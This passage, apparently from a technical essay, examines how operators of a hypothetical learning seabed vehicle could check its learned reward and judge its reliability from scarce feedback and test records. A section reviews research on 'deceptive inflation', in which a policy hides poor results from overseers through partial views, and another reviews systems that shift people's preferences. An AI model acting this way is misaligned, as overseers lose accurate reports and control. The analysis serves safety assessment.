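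Operators can also check which features the learned reward depends on. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a self-driving car whose training data shows dogs only with people. Rewards for stopping for "people with dogs" and for "people or dogs" both fit that data. In the paper's method, a tester picks a familiar scene, such as a person with a dog, and asks how much each feature contributes to the reward there. A low weight on "dog" reveals the fault before the car encounters a dog without a person. The tester then chooses the better of two explanations, each generated from a different candidate reward, and an algorithm refits the reward to agree with the choice.

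In five small test tasks, more data of the same kind did not solve the problem. As the number of training runs rose from 2 to 2,048, accuracy stopped improving at 128 runs for simple weighted-sum rewards and at 1,024 for neural networks. Explanations did help. In a task where the training data contained no lava, the ordinary method earned an average reward of −7.72 in the new setting, while the method with explanations earned −2.50, the best possible score.

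The type of explanation matters, though. Saliency maps, which show how strongly a feature counts but not whether it counts for or against, lowered the average reward in the dog task from −4.19 to −15.6. The theory is also more optimistic than the experiments. Each ranking of two random explanations halves the set of possible weighted-sum rewards on average, so removing x per cent of the ambiguity takes

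k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

rankings, or seven for 99 per cent. In the experiments, accuracy kept improving up to 64 rankings for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks. Limpet exchanges only about 260 messages in its entire mission, but its operators could ask these questions of a copy of the reward model on shore, without using the link. Under onboard learning, Limpet would first have to send up its current weights.

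### Side effects nobody asked about

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) defines negative side effects as the "immediate, undesired, unmodeled effects" of a robot's actions. The squashed mud in Limpet's samples is an example. The objective omitted old tracks because nobody had thought to include them, and no number of labels about slope and energy would have added them.

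Anand and Saisubramanian's robot starts out assuming that its actions are harmless. It groups similar situations together and concentrates its questions on the groups where recent answers contradicted its predictions. From the answers it learns a penalty for each action: 0 for no side effect, 5 for a mild one and 10 for a severe one. It then plans with the combined objective

reward = (weight on task × task reward) + (weight on side effects × learned penalty), with the penalty counting as a cost.

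In four simulated tasks, this did at least as well as the alternatives, including asking about randomly chosen situations. Avoiding damage also made the work slower. In a city navigation task where crossing grass was a mild side effect, the average cost of reaching the goal was 36.1 for a robot that ignored side effects and 49.2 for one that used the learned penalties.

Limpet's operators would have a harder time because the method assumes immediate and accurate feedback. The researchers also simulated the people who gave the feedback. Their robots needed the least of it when the simulated person corrected each bad action as it happened, which would require constant supervision. Approvals and rankings, which operators could send over a weekly link, worked less well on their own. The definition also leaves out delayed harm. If Limpet's tracks stir up sediment that smothers animals a month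 later, Limpet will have moved on and no report will show the deaths.

*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) describes another remedy, in which people make small changes to the robot's surroundings so that its side effects do less harm. This needs somebody on site, so the closest Limpet's owners could come is to choose a less fragile area before departure.

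### Feedback that depends on the current policy

A person's judgement of an action can also change because the robot's policy has changed. According to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a trainer may praise a robot warmly for a small improvement and stop praising the same action once the robot does it every time. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reports experiments in which the robot's current policy influenced people's numerical feedback.

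One way to model such feedback is as an *advantage*, the value of an action minus the value of what the policy would normally do. Suppose the operators value a mud route at 4 and a ridge at 6. While Limpet normally takes the mud, the ridge earns 6 − 4 = +2. Once Limpet normally takes the ridge, the ridge earns 6 − 6 = 0. A reward model that treats both scores as fixed measures of the ridge's value will average them to +1, and may represent the operators as valuing ridges less than before.

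COACH, the training algorithm in the 2017 work, treats feedback as an advantage, and the researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot several behaviours. However, in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can learn poor behaviour under each of three plausible interpretations of a trainer's feedback, including the advantage. They proved that a modified version converges under all three.

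Trainers may also raise their standards over time. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) proposes that people reward a beginner for trying but later expect results. It bases this on two of three video-game tasks, in which similar behaviour received very different scores, although careless scoring could produce the same pattern. Rankings avoid part of this problem, because a ranking of the ridge above the mud still holds whichever route Limpet normally takes. If operators send scores instead, they should record which version of the policy they were judging.

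### Feedback that depends on what operators could see

Limpet's operators judge a week's driving from a few kilobytes of data. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when a training algorithm assumes that people saw everything, but they saw only part. The algorithm then favours behaviour that looks good to them:

apparent value = sum over the possible events of (operators' belief in the event × its value)

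For example, suppose a fresh sample is worth 10 points to the biologists and a squashed one 2. The operators can tell which it is from a close-up picture but not from a wide shot. When they see a wide shot, they think there is an 80 per cent chance that the sample is fresh, so they value it at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. Limpet uses 3 points' worth of energy to drive to fresh ground, so a fresh sample with a close-up has a net value of 7. Staying on the old tracks and sending a wide shot uses no extra energy and appears to be worth 8.4, although its true value is 2. If the policy controls the camera, training will favour squashed samples and wide shots. It will favour fresh samples and close-ups only if the operators think the chance that a sample in a wide shot is fresh is below 62.5 per cent.

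Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the policy gets a better rating by making people overestimate its results. It requires no intention to deceive. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, in which the policy wastes effort proving that it did well. If the operators are too suspicious, Limpet might use half its energy going back to photograph good samples. Lang and colleagues proved that if training on partial views produces a policy that is not truly the best, that policy must show at least one of these faults compared with a best policy that the feedback did not rate highest. The result assumes that a given event always looks the same to the operators, and it holds even with unlimited labels.

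Telling the algorithm what the operators could see, and what they would infer from it, helps in some cases. In four small simulated examples where ordinary training missed the best policy, this correction found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. They also showed that some ambiguity can be impossible to remove. If two events look identical to the operators, the algorithm can learn only an average value for the pair from the operators' labels. The correction also needs an accurate model of the operators' beliefs, which can differ from person to person.

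The reward model can also have less information than the operator. In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, a policy trained on the reward model succeeded 4 per cent of the time when the model's inputs left out the food, and 97 per cent when they included it. Similarly, a biologist on shore might judge pictures by whether they show a rare worm that is missing from Limpet's list of visual types.

### Reconstructing why a system acted

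Operators give better feedback if they know why the vehicle did something. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) distinguish between perceiving a situation, reasoning about it and selecting an action, and argue that performance tests alone cannot establish which of these failed. If Limpet crossed soft mud because its sonar misread the ridge as a cliff, an operator who ranked the ridge above the mud would change Limpet's learned preferences even though the fault was in the sonar. Sparrow and colleagues add that it is hard even to predict what states a system might reach if it keeps learning after deployment.

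In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (2022), Castano, Vaquero and colleagues studied this problem at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), using an imaginary mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. The spacecraft's onboard planner does not learn. It receives goals from the ground and reschedules observations when something unexpected happens. Engineers on a conventional mission usually compare the returned data with one prediction, but with this planner they may have thousands of predictions, many of them acceptable. The link to Earth is also too slow to return everything the planner used. If the spacecraft reports no gas plume on Triton, there may have been none, or the detector's threshold may have been too high, or the sensor may have been badly set.

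The JPL team built mock-ups of tools to help, and six people tried them over three days. They planned for the spacecraft to photograph a new plume only if it was still there. In the simulated flight, the camera reset itself, and the spacecraft photographed the new plume but only the less important of the original targets. The participants compared the returned data with groups of predicted outcomes to work out what had happened. They generally completed their tasks, and the findings were broadly favourable.

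However, two of the six belonged to the project team, and a facilitator operated the mock-ups for everyone. The study did not measure how often people explained a decision correctly, or whether they did better than with existing tools. Castano and colleagues argue convincingly that reconstruction is difficult, but did not measure how difficult. Reconstruction would be harder with onboard learning, because a ground simulation of last month's policy may not predict what this month's policy does.

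### Preferences that change, and teams that change

What operators want will probably change over five years. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what a system should aim for when people's preferences change and when the system itself can change them.

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first showing at −100, but it converts him, and he rates each later one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them gains from converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Limpet could also influence the biologists, though less strongly. If its policy sends mostly pictures of sea cucumbers, they may build their research around sea cucumbers and start to rate those pictures more highly. Planning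 only one week at a time would remove some of the incentive to influence them, but Carroll and colleagues show that short horizons can also hide the long-term costs of influence, as with clickbait.

Training only on the first year's preferences creates a different problem, *lock-in*, where the system keeps serving wishes people have since abandoned. Periodic retraining may not fix this, because people whose preferences the system has already shaped may ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, and each either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious to be useful.

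One of the cautious ones could suit a mission with successive teams. It accepts a policy only if every version of the person's preferences rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. For Limpet, each team could count as a version, and "doing nothing" could mean keeping the original policy. With invented scores, the test would work like this:

| Plan | Animal team | Carbon team | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
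| Keep the original policy | 4 | 4 | Baseline |
| Favour animal sites | 9 | 2 | Reject |
| Favour carbon-rich mud | 3 | 8 | Reject |
| Alternate between them | 6 | 5 | Accept |

If no compromise plan existed, the test would leave Limpet with its original policy, however much the current team disliked it.

Operators may change their rankings because they have learned more, even if their preferences have stayed the same. In year one they are still learning about the seabed, and may rank a ridge highly because they do not yet know how ridges wear out the tracks. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer what somebody wants while that person is still learning how to get it. It proves guarantees for some methods and settings, and proves that in others no guarantee is possible.

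New staff pose a related problem. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) considers models that adapt to a new person from a few examples, without retraining. It proves that choices between two options alone cannot give such a model enough information to adapt to every new person. Adding the time each person took to choose solves this in theory, because response times help reveal how strong a preference is. Limpet's operators could record these times on shore and send them in a few extra bits. But the proof relies on a standard model of individual decision-making and on several independent people with the same preferences, and neither assumption fits a team that spends an afternoon arguing over one ranking.

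*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences, which would require measuring the shift. Limpet's operators could do this with little effort by ranking the same stored pictures every year and asking each newcomer to rank them too. This would use no link capacity, and because the pictures stay the same, any change in the rankings would come from the people and not from the seabed. The sponsors would still have to decide whose preferences the policy should follow.

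### Holding back some labels

The operators could also keep every fifth label out of training and use it for validation. At one label a week, they would need almost four years to collect 40 validation labels. If the reward model predicted 36 of them correctly, its measured accuracy would be 90 per cent, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 77 to 96 per cent.

More labels would narrow that range, but they would not fix the larger problem, which is that Limpet chooses which pictures the operators label. Suppose 70 per cent of its photographs show firm ground and 30 per cent show ooze, and the reward model correctly predicts the operators' verdict for 95 per cent of the firm ground but only 40 per cent of the ooze. Its accuracy over all the photographs is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 40 = 78.5 per cent. If Limpet sends only pictures of ground it is likely to cross, 98 per cent of them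 might show firm ground. The score on the held-back labels would then be 0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 40 = 93.9 per cent, and a set of 40 would probably include at most one picture of ooze. A vehicle that sent its most uncertain pictures would bias the score downward, because the validation set would consist mainly of hard cases.

Choosing pictures at random solves part of this problem. Limpet could number its pictures, and after each drive the operators could pick a number at random and request that picture. The request would take only a few bytes, and because it would arrive after the drive, the policy could not affect which stored picture Limpet sent back.

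Asking random questions means either sending more pictures or learning less. If one question in five is random, Limpet gets 52 random labels over the mission and 208 chosen for their usefulness. A robot usually learns less from random questions, which never did better than questions chosen by regret in Jamieson and colleagues' simulations. To keep all 260 chosen questions, Limpet would have to send 52 extra pictures. Even then, a type of seabed that appears in 1 per cent of photographs has a 59 per cent chance of never appearing in the random set (0.99 to the power of 52).

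Random pictures also show only places where Limpet has been. Tien and colleagues' validation labels did not depend on a robot's choice of questions, but they still didn't reveal the spinning arm, because no arm had spun like that until the new policy existed. The operators therefore need to judge what each new policy does, as well as what the old one did. With gated updates, they could run the new policy in a simulator and compare its routes with the old policy's before sending it. In Tien and colleagues' study, watching the new policy once would have exposed the spinning, which 1,770 comparisons had not revealed.

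### Correcting errors as they appear

Operators might reply that the objective need not be perfect because they can correct errors as they appear, as Limpet's operators did in week 40. In Saisubramanian's similar approach to side effects, systems learn from problems that people discover after deployment, provided the problems are not catastrophic. Mahmud and colleagues object that deploying an unchecked reward and correcting it later can be unsafe, costly and slow.

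The reply is sound when an error is visible to the operators, is reversible, and develops more slowly than the contact cycle. A growing preference for soft ground could meet all three conditions. Track slip appears in the weekly report, a few bad drives waste only time and energy, and the damage builds up over months. But the cycle has to include the time needed for the correction. If the team takes three months to retrain and test a gated update, the error must stay tolerable for three months, unless the operators can override the policy in the meantime.

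Other errors fail at least one of these conditions. Operators can't see that samples are squashed when wide shots hide the damage. A policy that has gradually changed what the biologists want may never look wrong to them. Operators may see in the next picture that the vehicle has crushed a slow-growing coral, but no later ranking will restore it. A slide into a trench could be over in minutes, so the operators' correction would help only the next vehicle.

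## How much trouble-free operation proves

A vehicle that has never slid into a trench may be safe or just lucky. Operators who cannot risk waiting for the first serious failure must judge the vehicle's safety from a record without one. A short calculation shows how much evidence of safety such a record provides.

### The bound from a clean record

Count a failure as any route that strands or damages Limpet, and suppose that every weekly decision carries the same chance p of one. If the decisions are independent, the chance of n decisions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. At p = 10 per cent, Limpet would get through 26 weeks cleanly only about 6 per cent of the time, so half a clean year is fairly good evidence against a rate that high. By convention, statisticians reject every value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value that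 survives makes (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05, which gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The shortcut gives slightly too high a figure for short records.

| Clean decisions in a row | Time at one a week | Upper bound on failures per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 week | 95% |
| 13 | 3 months | 21% |
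| 52 | 1 year | 5.6% |
| 260 | 5 years | 1.15% |
| About 30,000 | About 575 years | 0.01% (one in 10,000) |

Five years without a failure is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Such a record cannot rule out a true failure rate of 1.15 per cent, and at that rate a second five-year mission would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure.

The same arithmetic applies to cars. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that it would take 275 million miles of test driving to show, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate of about one fatality per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and Limpet has no fleet across which to divide the testing.

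If the operators update the policy every 13 weeks, the mission goes through 20 versions. If evidence from earlier versions does not count, the bound for each version never falls below 21 per cent. If the policy learns onboard after every decision, each version makes only one decision, and the bound is a useless 95 per cent. A fixed planner such as Perseverance's avoids this problem because all its drives count as evidence about the same planner.

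The full 260 weeks still bound a changing policy's average failure rate across all its versions at about 1.15 per cent. But the average would also be low if 19 versions were excellent and one failed a fifth of the time, and the operators need to know the failure rate of the version that is running now.

### Four premises, and what learning does to them

The calculation assumes that the decisions are independent, conditions stay stable, operators notice every failure, and the system does not change. Learning violates the last assumption by definition and can make the other three less likely to hold.

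Independence between decisions is doubtful even for a frozen policy. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that makes a series of mistakes after a sudden change in driving conditions. Limpet might spend a month on one treacherous slope. If its decisions succeeded or failed together in blocks of four weeks, 260 decisions would count as only 65 independent ones, and the bound would rise to 4.5 per cent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Learning links decisions further, because one misleading ranking can affect every route Limpet chooses afterwards.

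Conditions matter because p is the failure rate for a particular mix of seabed, and retraining can change p. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) account for changed conditions by giving both the probability of safe behaviour if the tested model still holds and the confidence that it holds in the new environment. Their test cases included a simulated car with a fixed, already trained controller. For a policy that keeps learning, both numbers would need to be recalculated because its behaviour changes as well as its surroundings.

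If the operators notice only half of the failures, 260 weeks with no recorded failures bounds the true failure rate at 2.3 per cent instead of 1.15. Logs that record failures imprecisely can also mislead. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies monitors that either allow or block a vehicle's planned move. Some logs record that the monitor was wrong but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. The paper shows that such logs can support over-optimistic claims even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

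They also point out that a safe outcome after braking does not prove that the braking was necessary. Similarly, Limpet never drove the ridge in week 40, so its operators cannot tell from a safe outcome whether avoiding the ridge was necessary. Learning can also favour behaviour that merely looks good in the weekly report, so visible failures may fall after retraining even if total failures do not.

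### Why testing alone cannot establish very low rates

Two papers from 1993 set out the classic case against relying on tests alone. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a level typical of aircraft control. At that rate, the software would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so testers with one copy would wait more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

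Having several separately written programs vote helps with this less than engineers sometimes hope, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. If three programs each failed once in 10,000 hours, and their failures were independent, two would fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs, shared errors were much more common than they would be if the versions failed independently. They add that if two of the three programs failed together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably not reveal it. Two versions of Limpet's route scorer trained on the same rankings would have an even more obvious source of shared mistakes.

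Their argument has an exception that helps Limpet. A system that decides rarely and can be tested quickly may be practical to test, because the testing time depends on how many decisions it makes during a mission and how long each one takes to test. In their calculation, a system with one input a month and a test time of a tenth of a second needs only 16 days, even for the one-in-a-billion target. If a simulated week of Limpet's mission took ten minutes to run, testing 30,000 decisions would take about seven months on one computer, or two days on 100 computers. Two days is short enough for the operators to repeat the tests for every gated update.

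Butler and Finelli caution that slow systems usually take longer to run each input, and that someone or something must also check each answer. For Limpet, the larger difficulty is that the resulting bound would apply only to the simulated seabed.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They used Bayesian statistics, which start from a *prior*, a set of beliefs about the failure rate before testing, and revise it in the light of the results. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing, they derive:

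chance of lasting a further time t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Here t₀ is the time the system has already run without failure. When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After five failure-free years, Limpet would have an even chance of lasting another five, and a new version would have an even chance of lasting another 13 weeks after its first 13 failure-free weeks.

An observer who starts with a favourable prior can draw a stronger conclusion from the same trouble-free operation, but that conclusion then depends mostly on the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester wants an even chance that the system will run for a million hours without failing, but is willing to test it for only a thousand. The tester essentially has to believe the system has that chance before the test begins.

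Engineers also can't safely assume that each correction, such as a ranking that retrains Limpet, makes the system better. Reliability growth models, which predict future failures from a history of failures and fixes, usually assume that fixes work, at least on average. Littlewood and Strigini object that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can increase the failure rate. They also found that testing brings diminishing returns. In data from one command-and-control system, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130, because the common faults had been removed and the remaining ones rarely caused failures. In some large systems, reliability eventually levels off when another fix is as likely to do harm as good.

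### Counting what engineers knew beforehand

Failure-free operation is seldom the only evidence. Limpet's engineers would also have design reviews, simulations and earlier vehicles. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, the main reply to the 1993 arguments, is a method for counting this evidence without exaggerating it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed the original version in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011).

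An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify one in such detail. The conservative method needs only one or two statements that engineers can defend, such as "we are 90 per cent confident that the rate is at most one in 10,000". Its result is the least favourable one given by any prior that fits those statements.

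The least favourable prior puts the whole 90 per cent at exactly one in 10,000, the worst rate that the statement allows. It puts the other 10 per cent just above the rate that the engineers want to rule out. A much higher rate would probably have revealed itself in operation, whereas a rate just above the limit makes the claim false and is the hardest to detect. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, review the resulting formula. After n clean decisions:

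confidence = θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − r)^n]

Here g is the rate the engineers aimed for, θ is their prior confidence that they achieved it, and r is the rate they want to show.

With θ = 90 per cent, g = one in 10,000 and r = 1 per cent, Limpet needs 76 clean decisions to reach 95 per cent confidence. The simple bound requires 299, which is more than the whole mission provides. If a version lasts only 13 weeks, its clean decisions raise confidence from 90 to 91.1 per cent, so nearly all of that confidence comes from before deployment.

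The method therefore depends on engineers not overstating θ. If they can justify only 70 per cent, the number of decisions needed rises from 76 to 211. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, notes that the expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents are often wrong. The formula also relies on the same four premises as the simple bound. When the target is extreme, the method does not reduce testing enough to make it practical. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applied it to road deaths and found that the number of miles needed remained prohibitive.

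### Carrying confidence to a new version

To make an old version's record count towards a new one, the assessor needs some confidence that the new version is no worse. Call this confidence φ. Salako and colleagues derive several formulas for different kinds of belief. One applies when θ holds for both versions, θ is above 50 per cent and φ is higher than θ. If the old version made m clean decisions and the new one has made n, and a perfect version is possible, then:

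confidence = a / (a + b + c), where

- a = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − g)^(m+n), for the case where both versions meet the goal;
- b = (1 − φ)(1 − r)^n, for the case where the old version was perfect and the new one is just too unreliable;
- c = (φ − θ)(1 − r)^(m+n), for the case where both are just too unreliable.

Suppose Limpet's old version ran cleanly for 104 weeks and the new one has run cleanly for 13, with φ = 95 per cent and the other values as before.

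| Treatment of the old version's record | Confidence that the new version fails at most 1% of the time |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | 91.1% |
| Carry it over with φ = 95% | 93.4% |
| Count it as if nothing had changed | 96.6% |

In this example, a longer record for the old version raises the confidence to a peak of about 94.8 per cent, at roughly nine clean years, and then lowers it. The old version's clean decisions make it more likely that the old version was nearly perfect, but they don't make case b less likely. The engineers never stated that a nearly perfect old version makes a good new one more likely, so the method assumes the worst case. Salako and colleagues recommend using such odd results to check whether the stated beliefs leave out something the evidence supports.

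A British defence project on learning-enabled underwater vehicles partly funded the work of Salako and colleagues, but their worked examples are reactor protection software and a self-driving car, neither of which learns in operation. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, also keep the system fixed. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving, and they report that 1,000 trouble-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. They leave software updates to future work.

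Salako and colleagues suggest estimating φ from how often similar changes have made a system less reliable. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for an observer with no other information: after k successes in k attempts, the expected chance of another success is (k + 1)/(k + 2). If Limpet's first 19 updates had all been harmless, the expected chance that the next would be harmless too would be 20/21, or about 95 per cent. But 13 clean weeks are only weak evidence that an update was harmless. Tests on shore would have to supply most of the evidence, and they are much easier to do with gated updates than with onboard learning. Even if each of 20 successive updates has an independent 95 per cent chance of being no worse than the version before, the chance that none made things worse is only 36 per cent.

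It also matters how bad the new version could be if it is worse. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, consider an old system whose failure rate is known exactly. If that rate is one in 10,000 and the assessor is 95 per cent confident that the replacement is no worse, the replacement's expected failure rate could be as high as 5 per cent, because the replacement might fail every time if it is worse. A few tests without failures rule out such extremes. In one of their examples, with somewhat different beliefs, ten such tests reduce the worst-case expected rate from 11 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. They also warn that using the old system's prior for the new one, though it looks cautious, can be too optimistic even if the new system is certain to be at least as good.

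A short, restricted trial is therefore more useful than its length suggests. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes limiting a new system's operation at first and extending it as safe operation builds confidence. Limpet could run each new version on gentle ground for a few weeks, although trouble-free operation there would be little evidence of safety on ridges.

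Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) point out in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* that online learning can invalidate an assurance case, the structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence. They think it makes more sense to revise that argument at well-defined points between missions. Limpet has only one mission, so its nearest equivalent to a break between missions would be a pause at a sampling site.

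### Estimating a new policy from the old one's logs

Before sending a new policy, operators can also use the old version's record to estimate how the new one would have performed, which is called *off-policy evaluation*. Its basic method, importance weighting, gives more weight to logged decisions that the new policy would make more often than the old one, and less weight to those it would make less often.

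Suppose the old policy chose routes at random, taking ridges 20 per cent of the time and mud 80 per cent, while a candidate policy would take ridges 60 per cent of the time and mud 40 per cent. Over 100 logged weeks, say, Limpet collected good samples on 18 of 20 ridge routes and 56 of 80 mud routes, a success rate of 74 per cent. To estimate the candidate policy's success rate, each logged ridge route gets a weight of 60 ÷ 20 = 3, and each logged mud route a weight of 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5. The estimate is (18 × 3 + 56 × 0.5) / 100 = 82 per cent.

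When decisions affect one another, as they do if one long climb leaves less battery for the next, the method has to weight whole sequences:

estimate = average over logged sequences of (weight × result of the sequence)

weight = product, over every decision in the sequence, of (new policy's probability of the action taken ÷ old policy's probability of that action)

The weights average 1, so the estimate is right on average. The trouble is their spread. In the example, the average squared weight for one decision is 0.2 × 3² + 0.8 × 0.5² = 2, which makes the variance of the weight 2 − 1 = 1. If these probabilities are the same every week, the average square multiplies with each decision, so for T decisions:

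variance of the weight = 2^T − 1

For 13 decisions this is 8,191. Nearly all logged sequences get a tiny weight, and the few with many ridges dominate the estimate. As a rough guide, 8,192 logged sequences provide about as much information as one sequence driven by the new policy. Limpet's whole mission contains 20 sequences of 13 weeks.

Smaller changes are much easier to evaluate. If the candidate took ridges 25 per cent of the time instead of 60, the average squared weight over 13 decisions would be 1.22, and most of the information would remain. Over 260 decisions, it would still grow to about 56. Operators could treat each week separately to avoid multiplying weights, but only if one week's route does not affect the next. They could also fill in missing results with a learned model of the seabed, which lowers the variance but adds the model's errors.

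Limpet's logs would also have to include the kinds of choices a new policy would make. If Limpet always picks the highest-scoring route, its log has no data on other routes to reweight. The operators would have to let Limpet choose at random now and then, within safe limits, and record the probability of each choice. Even then, this method cannot show that a new policy is safe if the log contains no failures. Every weight multiplies a failure count of zero, so the estimated failure rate is zero for any candidate, including a dangerous one.

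### Accepting only changes that beat a lower bound

An estimate of 82 per cent for a new policy, against 74 for the current one, could be due to luck. *High-confidence policy improvement* accepts a new policy only if a lower confidence bound on its performance is higher than the current policy's performance. The operators test the new policy on part of the log that they did not use to train it.

One standard lower bound, Hoeffding's inequality, makes no assumption about the shape of the data beyond its range:

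lower bound = estimate − range × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the accepted risk that the bound is too high. In the one-decision example, weighted results run from 0 to 3, a range of 3. With δ = 5 per cent and 100 test decisions, the margin is 37 percentage points, and the lower bound is 82 − 37 = 45 per cent. The operators would reject the candidate, even though it may well be better.

Confirming an 8-point gain with this bound would take about 2,100 decisions, or 40 years. A less strict bound, which assumes that the average follows a normal distribution, would take about 460, or nearly nine years. Both figures are calculated as if the current policy's 74 per cent were known exactly. With the strict bound and all 260 of Limpet's decisions as test data, the estimated gain would have to be at least 23 points to pass.

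Repeated updates require an even stricter test. If the operators tested 20 candidates that were all slightly worse than the current policy, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance of accepting at least one would be as high as 64 per cent. They could keep the total risk at 5 per cent by allowing 0.25 per cent per test, but this would make every margin about 1.4 times as wide. Alarms that accumulate evidence during the mission could catch some of the worse policies that pass.

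The rule protects Limpet from updates that only seem better, but it also keeps known faults in place when data is scarce. After the complaint about squashed mud, the operators might have to wait years for a correction to pass a statistical test, even though its benefit is obvious to every biologist on the team. The rule also compares policies only on the measured result. If the reward model scores a squashed sample as good, a policy that squashes more samples can pass the test with high confidence.

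## Mathematical proof for a policy that may change

Five clean years would show how Limpet handled 260 situations. A mathematical proof can cover every situation in a defined set, including ones the vehicle has never met, and it requires no time at sea. But engineers have to describe the policy, the situations and the safety property exactly. If the policy is a neural network, that description includes its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. The next lesson can change those weights, and the proof would then apply to a policy that Limpet no longer runs.

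### Bounding what a network can output

The smallest useful proof covers only the network. In a common type of network, each hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. A verification program can run a range of inputs through these calculations using *interval arithmetic*, which tracks the lowest and highest value each step could produce.

Suppose a tiny network sets Limpet's speed from the firmness of the ground, f, and the battery level, b, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

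h₁ = max(0, f + b)

h₂ = max(0, f − b)

speed = h₁ − h₂

Limpet has no rear camera, so the engineers want to prove that the speed is never negative. The sum f + b lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The difference f − b lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The speed is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. A speed of −1 would need h₁ = 0, which happens only when both inputs are 0, and h₂ = 1, which happens only when f is 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent, although they share the same inputs. Splitting the problem into two cases solves this:

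- If f is less than b, then h₂ is 0 and the speed equals h₁, which is never negative.
- If f is at least b, then the speed is (f + b) − (f − b) = 2b, which is never negative.

Most modern verifiers automate this procedure, called *branch and bound*. They calculate bounds, split any case the bounds don't settle, and repeat until they have proved every case or found a real counterexample. Each extra neuron can double the number of cases. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, note that the problem is NP-complete for networks of this type, so no known method is always fast. Choosing well what to split helps a great deal, though. In one example from Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, a verifier settled a property of a 512-neuron network after examining 345 subproblems out of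 a possible 2⁵¹² combinations.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between such programs. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which suits safety work, where a false proof is much worse than no proof. The paper also explains that many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers round, and two computers can round differently. The lowest speed in Limpet's example is exactly zero, so rounding on the vehicle's processor could produce a slightly negative speed that the proof rules out. Engineers can guard against this by proving a slightly stricter property than they need.

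### Following the vehicle over time

A network that never commands reverse can still drive Limpet forwards into a trench. To rule that out, the engineers need a proof about the closed loop, in which the network's output moves the vehicle and the vehicle's new position changes the network's next input.

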